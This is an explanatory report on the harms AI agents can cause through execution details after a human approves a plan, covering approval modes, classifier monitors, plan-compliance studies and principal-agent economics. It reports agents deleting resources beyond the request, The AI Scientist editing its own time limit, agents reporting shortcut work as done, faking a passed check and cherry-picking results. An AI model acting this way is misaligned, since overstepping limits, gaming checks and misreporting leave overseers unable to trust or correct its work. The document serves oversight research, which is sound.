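# Harms in the Details an AI Chooses After a Human Approves the Plan

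## What the approver sees and what the agent decides

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or placing orders. The person in charge usually doesn't watch each action, but approves a goal or a list of steps before the agent begins and looks at the result when it has finished. Under this arrangement, called plan approval, the agent can cause harm after the approval through choices that the plan did not settle.

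A goal is the outcome the person wants, and a plan is the list of steps the agent proposes for reaching it. An execution detail is a choice that the approved plan left open and that the agent makes while carrying it out. The level of review is the finest level of detail that a person inspects before it takes effect. Someone who reads only the list of steps reviews at the level of the plan, even if the agent leaves a complete log.

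### From a goal to a tool call

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model cannot access a database or a file directly. The software around it supplies a list of tools. When the model writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and parameters, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A tool call to a database might contain a server address, a login and a command.

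*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a common design that splits an agent's work between a planner and an executor. The planner turns a request, which is often ambiguous, into a sequence of subtasks. The executor carries out the subtasks one at a time, making the tool calls for each. Other agents plan only one step ahead, reading the result of each action before deciding on the next. They adapt quickly but give a supervisor no list of steps to approve. A full plan lets a person inspect the steps before the executor starts.

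How much the executor decides depends on its design. Del Rosario and colleagues describe executors ranging from a simple loop that calls ready-made functions, to a small language model that picks the tool and its parameters, to a complete agent. With ready-made functions, a programmer has settled most of the details in advance, whereas a complete agent settles them as it works. An approver could therefore read the same five-line plan in both cases and be agreeing to very different things.

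### Five steps and twenty open choices

Suppose a retailer wants to move 200,000 customer records from one table in an ageing database to a new database. An employee gives an agent that goal. The agent inspects the old database and proposes five steps, which the employee reads, finds sensible and approves.

| Approved step | What the agent still has to choose | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the customer table | Which server to read from (the live one, or a duplicate that may lag behind it); which credentials to log in with; where to store the backup; whether to test that it restores | 4 |
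| 2. Create a matching table in the new database | Which server to create it on (test or live); what type of data each column holds; which text encoding to use; which rules against duplicates to carry over; who may read the table | 5 |
| 3. Copy the rows | What happens to malformed rows; whether staff can go on editing records meanwhile; how many rows to move at a time; what to do when a batch fails halfway | 4 |
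| 4. Check the copy and switch the shop's software to it | What counts as a match; how many mismatches to tolerate; at what hour to switch; how to switch back | 4 |
| 5. Delete the old table | When to delete it; whether to erase or archive it; whether to delete other tables that depend on it | 3 |

That makes twenty execution details for a five-line plan, and a database engineer could add more. If each choice had only two options, and every combination were possible, the agent could carry out the plan in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways, all consistent with the text the employee approved. Most of these differ in ways nobody would mind. For example, the number of rows in a batch mainly affects how long the copy takes. But the choice of credentials can matter more. An administrator's login and a restricted one work equally well for the planned task, but if the agent issues a mistaken command, the administrator's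 login lets it do far more damage.

Some choices do little harm alone but a lot together. Suppose 1,400 of the rows hold dates that the new database rejects. The agent sets the copy to skip rows that fail, which is an ordinary option in tools of this kind. It then compares the two tables with a tolerance of one per cent. The missing rows come to 0.7 per cent, so the check passes and the agent deletes the old table. No step failed and the agent followed the plan, but the retailer has lost 1,400 customers from its working records. This is a silent failure, a result that passes the checks in place but still contains the harm. The retailer's chance of getting the records back depends on where the agent chose to put the backup in step one and whether anyone confirmed then that it restores.

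The retailer is invented, but open choices of this sort cause trouble in practice. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents with its own coding agent. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Both requests were reasonable, but they left the agent to decide which job or branches to delete.

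### Delegating an action and delegating discretion

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. Passi had explored the idea in a paper the year before. Passi and Singh's evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent could produce an acceptable number by an unacceptable method. An agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan, for instance by misreading what the user wanted, or when it turns the plan into actions, by making a false assumption or mishandling an unusual case. Plan approval gives a person the chance to catch a misread goal, but it comes too early to catch a false assumption the agent makes while carrying out the plan.

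Passi and Singh also distinguish delegating an action, which means handing over the performance of a task, from delegating discretion, which means handing over the judgement about which procedure the task should follow. The retailer's employee could have delegated little more than action by writing a script with all twenty choices filled in and telling the agent to run it. Instead, the employee approved five steps and so left the twenty choices to the agent, probably without thinking of them as choices.

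A longer plan helps up to a point. The employee could add a line requiring the agent to stop at any malformed row. But Passi and Singh identify problems with both minimal and maximal guidance. An agent given minimal guidance may misread the goal or overlook a constraint, while maximal guidance requires the user to spell out every important detail, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Some choices also do not exist yet when the person reads the plan. Unless somebody has already examined the data, nobody knows about the 1,400 bad dates until the copy reaches them.

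### Why people approve plans

Checking every action before it ran would let a person see what the plan left open, but Passi and Singh observe that it would also take away much of an agent's practical value. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the area where the agent could act freely, and 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. If each interruption took thirty seconds, the 720 would take six hours of someone's time, and the other 9,280 actions would still have gone ahead without a person's approval.

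Some people respond to frequent permission prompts by checking less. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, write standing permissions that cover almost any command, or approve commands without fully understanding them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It also reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

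Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and because rejecting a plan in Claude Code means sending it back for changes, a normal part of planning. Still, one would expect a person to read one page of proposed steps more carefully than the two-hundredth command of the day, and the figures fit that expectation. Plan approval requires a single decision, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy. These advantages explain why supervisors settle on it even when they know that it leaves details open.

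### The approval modes that coding agents offer

Coding agents now let users choose how much to inspect, and often let them change the setting during a task. Claude Code has more settings than most. In plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A mode for accepting edits lets it change files in its working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or look dangerous. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode. A bypass mode removes nearly all prompts and checks.

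When Claude Code presents a finished plan, the user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or keep planning. By approving the plan, the user therefore also chooses how closely to review the work that follows. In auto mode, the classifier continues to inspect actions, but no person reviews most of them.

In the retailer's case the classifier would offer some protection. It blocks production migrations by default, so an agent that tried to run the move on a live server should be blocked until the user authorised that specific action. The default rules also cover deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, but they have no entry for a copy that skips malformed rows. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

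OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which limits what the agent is technically able to do, from its approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, in a folder under version control, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside its working folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit anything outside that folder or to use the network. The user can send those requests to a reviewer agent through an option named Auto-review, or remove both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI also provides a plan mode, in which Codex gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan before it implements anything.

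Where a sandbox's boundary lies determines which details a person is shown. The retailer's new database is on another machine, so Codex would ask before connecting to it. The request might be a single command that runs a migration script. An employee who allows the command without reading the script also allows every choice in it, including how it handles malformed rows. So even when a person approves each action, they may not review the detail that causes the harm.

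Agents that work directly on company data have similar settings. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes three for its agent CoCo: default approvals, an automatic mode still in preview, and a bypass mode that turns off manual approval for every tool call. Bypass mode also covers commands in SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases. In that mode, the deletion in step five would run without a prompt.

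### Which details, checked by whom, and how many

None of these modes suits all twenty of the retailer's choices. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine actions or lets a serious one through. It recommends sorting actions by their impact and by how easy they are to reverse. Under this scheme, the agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while an operator is aware of them, and waits for explicit approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible.

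The agent would easily qualify to choose the batch size alone, while deleting the old table would wait for a person's approval. The malformed rows are harder to classify. A skipped row can be recovered while the old table exists but may be lost permanently afterwards, so whether the agent should skip rows in step three without asking depends on what happens to the old table in step five. Whoever sorts the details has to know how they affect one another, and that information is not in the five-line plan.

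Software and other AIs can do some of the checking. A short program can compare every row in the two tables, and another AI can read the migration script before it runs. The supervisor can arrange a full review, in which people, software or another AI inspect every execution detail. A sampling audit takes less work because it inspects only a chosen share of the details, but it usually happens after they have taken effect, which limits its use if the agent has already deleted a table. The supervisor can also impose a hard limit, a rule that software enforces and that neither the agent nor the approver can override in the moment, such as a database login without permission to delete anything. For each kind of detail, the supervisor has to decide whether it needs checking, who or what should check it, and how many of the agent's choices to check.

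## Checking how far an approved plan fixes what the agent does

How closely a supervisor needs to check an agent's choices depends partly on how many the approved plan already settles. Some researchers have studied this by letting people correct an agent's plan, its actions or both, and comparing the results. Others have compared the steps an agent declared with the actions it then took, without involving people.

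### What users caught in plans and in actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed how 248 people from an online research platform used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a repair and planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, and its tools were simulated, so it moved no real money. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action, or tool call.

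The experiment had a two-by-two design, with four groups of 60 to 64 people. About half of the participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to take it as written. Within each half, about half could check every action before it ran and accept it, send it back with feedback or replace it. The group that could edit the plan and then let the agent run on its own comes closest to plan approval. The table shows the share of correct results in three of the tasks and the average across all six.

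| What users could do | Currency exchange (task 1) | Alarms (task 4) | Trip to Japan (task 6) | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Edit the plan | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Check the actions | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

In task 6, the user asked for a week in Japan with seven sights, including the deer park at Nara on 4 October, and for hotels under 10,000 yen a night. The agent correctly planned to draw up itineraries, ask the user to select one and book the hotels. But when it ran on its own, it made the selection itself, usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and then booked hotels based on that itinerary. Only 6% of the results were correct when users took no part in the task, and editing the plan could not help because the plan was already correct.

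Checking the actions raised the figure to 23%, a statistically significant gain. More than three quarters of these users still got the wrong trip, although the agent had shown them its selection before acting on it. Users had to compare the itinerary with the original request to catch the mistake, and many evidently did not.

Task 1 went wrong in a different way. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step, but the agent turned each main step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Users who could only check the actions couldn't add the missing one, so none of them got a correct result. Users who could edit the plan could have split the step in two, but few did. Someone approving this plan would have seen both transactions and reasonably expected the agent to carry out both.

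Most participants expected the flawed plans to work. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. Among users who took the plans as written, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. The test was fairly hard on participants, because the flaw in task 1 broke a formatting rule they had only just learned in a tutorial. But an ordinary approver usually knows even less about how the software turns steps into actions.

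Editing also made the three correct plans worse. They started with the top score of 5 on the study's quality scale, and their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit them. In the alarm task, correct results dropped from 95% to 75% when users could edit the plan and the agent then ran alone. The flawed currency plan improved with editing, from 2.0 to about 2.4. Across all six tasks, the groups' results did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not support the idea that involving a person in planning generally improves the outcome.

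He and colleagues also examined failures that followed a good plan. The plan had the top score in 717 runs, and 235 of these, about a third, still ended in a wrong result. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent called the right tools but got at least one parameter wrong. In another 48.5% it produced no valid action, and in the rest it chose the wrong tool. An invalid action usually causes a noticeable error, but a wrong parameter, like the wrong itinerary in task 6, can go through without any error. By this count, about 16% of the runs with a top-scoring plan failed with a wrong parameter.

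Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5-turbo, so these rates should not be applied to them, but newer models still have difficulty. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents correct plans for 104 tasks on live websites. They had built the plans from expert annotations and corrected them by hand. With GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, the agent completed every step of the plan in 38.5% of tasks and succeeded in 36.4%. Two other low-cost models did worse. The plans averaged about three steps but took about seven actions to carry out, so the agent had to choose most of the clicks itself. About one in six actions took place outside the task's website. An agent that finds a shop's opening hours on another site may appear to have completed the step, but the hours could be out of date.

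### Matching declared steps to actions

In both of these studies, the agent was at least trying to carry out the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents keep to their own plans at all in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three models write a plan for each task and then work through the task in a generic loop, choosing one action at a time. The plan stayed in the text the model read, but the software did not enforce it.

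To score the runs, the researchers wrote a verifier, a program that applies fixed rules. It removes any part of the plan that does not call for an action, then tries to match each remaining step to an action in the log by the type of action and the object it concerns. A run passes only if every remaining step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions between the matches do not count against the run.

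In one example from a simulated household, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent went to one countertop, moved on to a second, took a mug from there and did the rest in order. The verifier's rules allow the detour, and every step in the plan matches something the agent did. The verifier doesn't check whether the agent took the right mug. Similarly, an agent that selected the wrong itinerary in task 6 would still have matched the step that called for a selection.

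The next table shows how often runs passed. Each range goes from the lowest pass rate among the three models to the highest, and every figure is averaged over three repetitions.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.5–27.4% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
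| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 12.1–25.4% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results vary more. Gemma 4 kept to its plan in only 12.1% of the software repairs, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 67.9% of tasks on WebArena, which the abstract's range leaves out. The 12.1% and 67.9% figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives higher figures for WebArena than the table does.

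Longer plans did worse almost everywhere, partly because a run fails if a single step lacks a match. If an agent had an 85% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it would complete 44% of five-step plans but only 20% of ten-step plans, without becoming any less careful. The researchers also stopped every run after 24 actions, so some agents may not have reached the last steps. The figures for the longest plans come from few runs.

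The verifier's judgement is also open to dispute. Two people independently read 100 of the household runs and decided whether each run had kept to its plan. They agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The verifier agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages are therefore rough, but the 25% figure would have to be very wrong for the true result to be reassuring.

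### Departures that did no harm

An agent can score low on keeping to its plan and still do good work. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 48% of runs but kept to its plan in only 27.4%, so at least a fifth of all runs succeeded while departing from the plan. An agent can have good reason to depart from its plan, for example by skipping the step of washing a mug that it finds already clean.

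Keeping to the plan does not guarantee success either. On WebArena, Gemma 4 kept to its plan in 61.4% of runs and succeeded in 30.4%, so at least half of the runs that followed the plan failed.

Oota and colleagues also had a model grade the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3, seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan, which is much the same information that a human approver has. The grades barely correlated with task success (−0.06 to 0.18). Most of the plans got high grades, which makes a strong correlation harder to find, and a person might judge better than the model did. Still, the result is consistent with what happened to the users who trusted plausible plans in the earlier experiment.

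### Executors that enforce the plan

If nothing holds the model to its plan, software can be built to enforce it. Oota and colleagues built four executors, each for a different type of plan. One runs a list of steps in order and never revises it. Another revises the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The last, called search, writes several plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a judge choose the best attempt.

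The best of the four raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The other two models also improved on both benchmarks. An approver should not expect gains this large from enforcing a list of steps alone.

The 92% came from search, which makes about three attempts at each task. Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain, since three attempts with the generic loop and the same judge reached 53%. But search depends on restarting from scratch, which a company cannot do after placing an order or deleting a table. The executor for fixed lists, which comes closest to what an approver has in mind, did much less well. With DeepSeek-V4, it reached 56% on the household tasks and 37% on the software repairs. On WebArena it reached 37%, against 47% for the generic loop, perhaps because tasks on websites often require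 a change of plan.

Enforcing the order of the steps also did not ensure the agent finished them. In one set of software repairs, the fixed-list executor completed its whole plan in only 1% of tasks. If a particular step must happen, such as a backup before a deletion, the supervisor needs to enforce that step specifically, because a general instruction to follow the plan does not enforce it.

### Scoring compliance

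The verifier gives each run a pass or a fail, but Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used a graded measure. They studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent across four models, including GPT-5 mini. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. They calculated three fractions for each run.

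- Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of activity that the agent added.

The compliance score is the geometric mean of the three, or (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). A score of 1 means the agent carried out every planned phase, in order, and added nothing.

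The retailer's migration shows that a run can score high and still do harm. Suppose the agent skips the backup, carries out the other four steps in order and adds one of its own, rebuilding an index. Coverage and order are each 4/5 and fidelity is 5/6, so the score is about 0.81, even though the agent deleted the old table with no backup. The run that silently dropped 1,400 customers would score a perfect 1.

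Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, especially on easier problems, where it went straight from reading the code to patching it. It also ran the project's existing tests without being told to, which is good practice but lowered its fidelity. For two of the four models, successful runs had significantly higher compliance than failed ones. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs had slightly lower compliance, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When the plan told the agents to patch first and write the test afterwards, one model kept writing the test first.

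Even so, all four models solved fewer problems when the researchers removed the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all of them, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up after it. A supervisor can easily do the same by having the software repeat the approved steps during a long run.

Labels for the phase of each action were also far more reliable than judgements about whole plans. Two annotators and the automatic method agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to, with a kappa of 0.99. It is easier to tell a patch from a test than to judge whether a whole run followed a plan written in ordinary language.

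### Evidence from stronger models

None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which probably keep to plans better. The closest evidence comes from *Harness-IF* (2026), which measured how well 12 models followed the written rules that coding agents receive, using 40,104 individual verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following 85.9% of the rules overall but only 78.6% of those that went against its usual way of working. Every other model also followed such rules less often. Approved steps are not quite the same as standing rules, but a supervisor should take most care over steps that require the agent to depart from its usual way of working.

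Newer models can also do work that nobody needed. In one task from *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in software engineering, the program could already split donations, but Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a second system to do the same job, with 267 tests that all passed. The best model on the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts. The benchmark does not measure compliance with a plan, so the pass rate is not a direct measure of how often such models depart from one.

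### Comparing the approved steps with the log

A supervisor can check how far plan approval works for a particular agent by comparing the approved steps with the log of actions from some completed runs, preferably on test data. The log should come from the software that runs the tools, because the agent's summary may leave things out. In one *sudo L7* task, Opus 5.5 opened its report by saying that it had fixed the fraud labelling, although known problems remained. Outright false reports seem to be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared what 14 coding-agent set-ups changed on disk with what they said, and most never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. But Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, each did so twice in 12 runs.

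The supervisor writes the matching actions next to each approved step and marks any step without an action, any step out of order and any action that belongs to no step. Each marked item needs an explanation, though there may be a good one. The supervisor then compares the parameters of the matched actions with the original request, not just the plan, because the plan may have left out the condition that matters. The sample runs that He and colleagues published show what this kind of check can find.

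| Task | Approved step | Actions in the log | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | Buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars | One purchase of euros | The sale is missing |
| 3. TV repair | Send the user the reservation number | A second, identical repair request | The action does not belong to the step |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Ask the user to select an itinerary | Selection of "route-1" | An action matches the step, but the route is wrong |

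Anyone who compares the steps with the log can find the first two faults in a minute. The third takes more work, because someone has to open the itinerary to see what "route-1" is and check it against the request. The fault in the retailer's migration would be even harder to find, because the log would contain all five steps in order with nothing added. The supervisor would have to notice the one parameter in the copy command that skips failed rows, or count the rows in the new table and find 198,600 instead of 200,000.

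## Listing the failures that plan approval misses

An approver who reads only the plan would miss the unsold dollars in the currency task and the retailer's 1,400 lost customers, but for different reasons. Knowing why the approver missed one fault helps a reviewer decide where to look for the next.

### Seven reasons an approver cannot see the harm

The table sorts failures by that reason. Each row gives a question for the reviewer and one way the failure could occur when the retailer moves 200,000 customer records.

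| Failure | Why the approver cannot see it | Question for the reviewer | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten requirement | Neither the request nor the plan mentions it | What would an experienced colleague take for granted here? | Customer data must stay in the country, but nobody wrote that down, and the agent stores the backup abroad |
| Wrong value or target | The plan names the action but not its parameters | Which server, file, account or amount did the agent use? | The agent backs up a duplicate database that is six hours out of date |
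| Side effect outside the task | The plan lists only the intended changes | What else changed? | To get its own login working, the agent lets every employee read the new table |
| Irreversible action used as a means | The plan gives the result, and the agent picks a destructive way to reach it | Could someone undo this action, and for how long? | To free space for the copy, the agent deletes last month's backups |
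| Acceptable steps with an unacceptable sum | The approver judges each step separately | What do all the steps add up to? | The agent skips bad rows, tolerates a 1% mismatch and deletes the old table |
| Check passed without the work | The approver sees only that the check passed | Would this check fail if the agent had done nothing? | The agent compares the new table with a file it exported from the new table |
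| Report that differs from the work | The approver reads the agent's summary instead of the log | Which entry in the log supports this claim? | The agent reports that the backup restores correctly, but it never tried to restore it |

These categories overlap. In the loss of the 1,400 customers, each step was acceptable but the combined result was not, and a check also passed on incomplete work. The reviewer doesn't have to choose between the two categories, because the question for either one leads to the skipped rows.

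Unwritten requirements are usually the hardest to find, since the reviewer has no text to compare the work with. A request for a login page seldom mentions security, so an agent can satisfy it with insecure code. Writing down more requirements takes effort and money. In one small experiment at the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the agent did slightly worse with a short prompt than with a long one that added intermediate steps and file conventions, but the long prompt cost more to run because it used more text.

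Side effects can include changes to the controls on the agent itself. Passi and Singh describe Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system the company introduced in 2024 to automate research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who had approved "run the experiment" would have had no reason to expect this.

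An irreversible action, such as deleting a database to clear an error, can look like a sensible shortcut when the agent takes it. In harm by accumulation, no single action looks wrong even afterwards. For example, if an agent splits one large purchase into five small ones, each below the amount that needs approval, a reviewer would approve each order on its own.

### Acceptable results from unacceptable methods

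The laboratory's own cases show that a reviewer may have to look well beyond the result. In one task, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light and compare how fast they moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average speed for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group, in effect copying that fly's data for all the others.

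That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted tolerance. In the table's terms, the agent passed the check without doing the work. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong number, and nobody would have known from the first result that the method was unsafe.

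The laboratory also has to guard against misaligned data, which is a wrong value inside a correct step. The agent's task is to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg on the ground) or swing (leg in the air). It calculates the leg's speed from its position, smooths out the noise and applies a cutoff. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent must also align them with a second file that records when the fly walks.

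Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in science, numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. If a leg changed between stance and swing every ten frames, the shift would mislabel one frame in ten.

The lead researcher has a quick visual check for this task, which uses a graph of the fly's leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The check catches large errors but misses a shift of one frame, because the lines still alternate after it. A reviewer needs to know which errors a check can detect, as well as whether the agent passed it.

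Passi and Singh also list a flawed reference among the problems that closer review can uncover. A reference is the answer or standard that a check compares the work with. If it is wrong, the check can fail good work or pass bad work. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example from TAU-bench, a widely used test of agents. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, but an agent that does nothing also passes. On this task, the do-nothing agent outscored o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model.

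Faults like this are common enough to plan for. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that researchers examined thousands of AI benchmarks and found as many as one in twenty invalid. Benchmarks get more scrutiny than the checks a company writes for a single project, so a supervisor should not assume in-house checks are any better. An easy precaution is to run the check once on work known to be bad. If the retailer's check still passes after someone removes 1,000 rows from the new table, it needs a stricter tolerance.

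Agents can also choose checks that favour them. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, another FAR.AI talk, describes tests of two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. The systems looked at test data during training, which is like seeing the exam questions in advance. They also picked easier benchmarks over representative ones and selected among their results. A paper that presents only the selected results may misrepresent the work even if every number in it is correct.

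### Formal and real authority

All of these failures can happen without the agent intending harm. Economists studied the underlying problem long before AI agents existed, in organisations where managers approve proposals from better-informed subordinates.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal (such as a chief executive) and a subordinate can each try to learn what the possible projects would yield. The subordinate then recommends one. If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she approves the recommendation because she might do worse by choosing blindly, which gives the subordinate real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

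When the principal keeps the right to decide, her expected payoff is

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is what her favourite project would yield, E is the chance that she learns the payoffs, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate's favourite project gives her a share α of B on average, so α measures how well their interests agree. The last term, g(E), is her cost of investigating.

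Suppose B is 100, and e and α are both 0.9. A principal who never investigates can expect 81. Full investigation would bring her 100, a gain of 19 minus the cost of investigating. If the subordinate improves until e and α are both 0.99, she expects 98 without investigating, and full investigation gains her only 2 before that cost. A sensible principal therefore investigates a good subordinate less, and real authority moves to the subordinate. Passi and Singh warn that people may find highly reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because they grow complacent. In the model, the principal investigates less even without complacency, because she gains less from investigating.

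Investigating an agent can also take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, and could probably have looked up the answer faster.

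Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have the same effect. A principal who oversees too many activities learns little about each and endorses many poor projects. When a decision is urgent, she investigates briefly or not at all. The employee who approves the retailer's plan between two meetings, with the agent waiting, is both overloaded and rushed.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect their boss to leave them alone, so a firm should always give its managers somewhat too much to oversee. An AI agent presumably doesn't become less motivated when a reviewer overrules it, so this argument for looser review mostly doesn't apply to AI.

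The model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. That assumption may not hold for an agent with access to a live database. If 99 out of 100 proposals were worth 100 each and the last was worth −10,000, the average would be −1, so approving them all would be worse than approving none. Aghion and Tirole note that where one project would cause a loss, an uninformed principal should approve a proposal only after the subordinate has disclosed verifiable information that rules out that project. For the retailer, that could mean asking for the output of a successful restore before approving the deletion of the old table.

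They also consider letting the subordinate start without approval while the principal keeps the option of stopping the project later, at a cost. She stops it only if the loss exceeds that cost. A team does roughly this when it lets an agent edit code freely and reverses bad edits afterwards. The approach cannot work for an irreversible action, because the action is already done by the time the principal learns of the loss.

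### Rewarding only what someone measures

Rewards also influence which details a worker attends to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. It opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills tested. In the model, attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

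Suppose the retailer hires a human contractor to move its records. The job includes measured work, copying rows until the check passes, and unmeasured work, finding out why some rows fail. If the contractor spends m hours a day on the measured work and n hours on the unmeasured work, the day's work is worth £100 × √(m × n) to the retailer. For a fixed wage, the contractor is content to work eight hours a day and divide them as the retailer asks. A bonus for each hour's worth of output makes it worthwhile for the contractor to work ten.

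| How the retailer pays | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 4 hours | 4 hours | £400 |
| Bonus for measured work, contractor keeps one hour for the rest | 9 hours | 1 hour | £300 |
| Bonus for measured work, contractor follows the bonus fully | 10 hours | 0 hours | £0 |
| Equal bonus for both, if the retailer could measure both | 5 hours | 5 hours | £500 |

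With the bonus, the contractor works two more hours, but the retailer gets a worse result. The drop to zero is extreme because, in this example, the unmeasured work is essential and the contractor can freely exchange one kind of hour for the other. Under those assumptions, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

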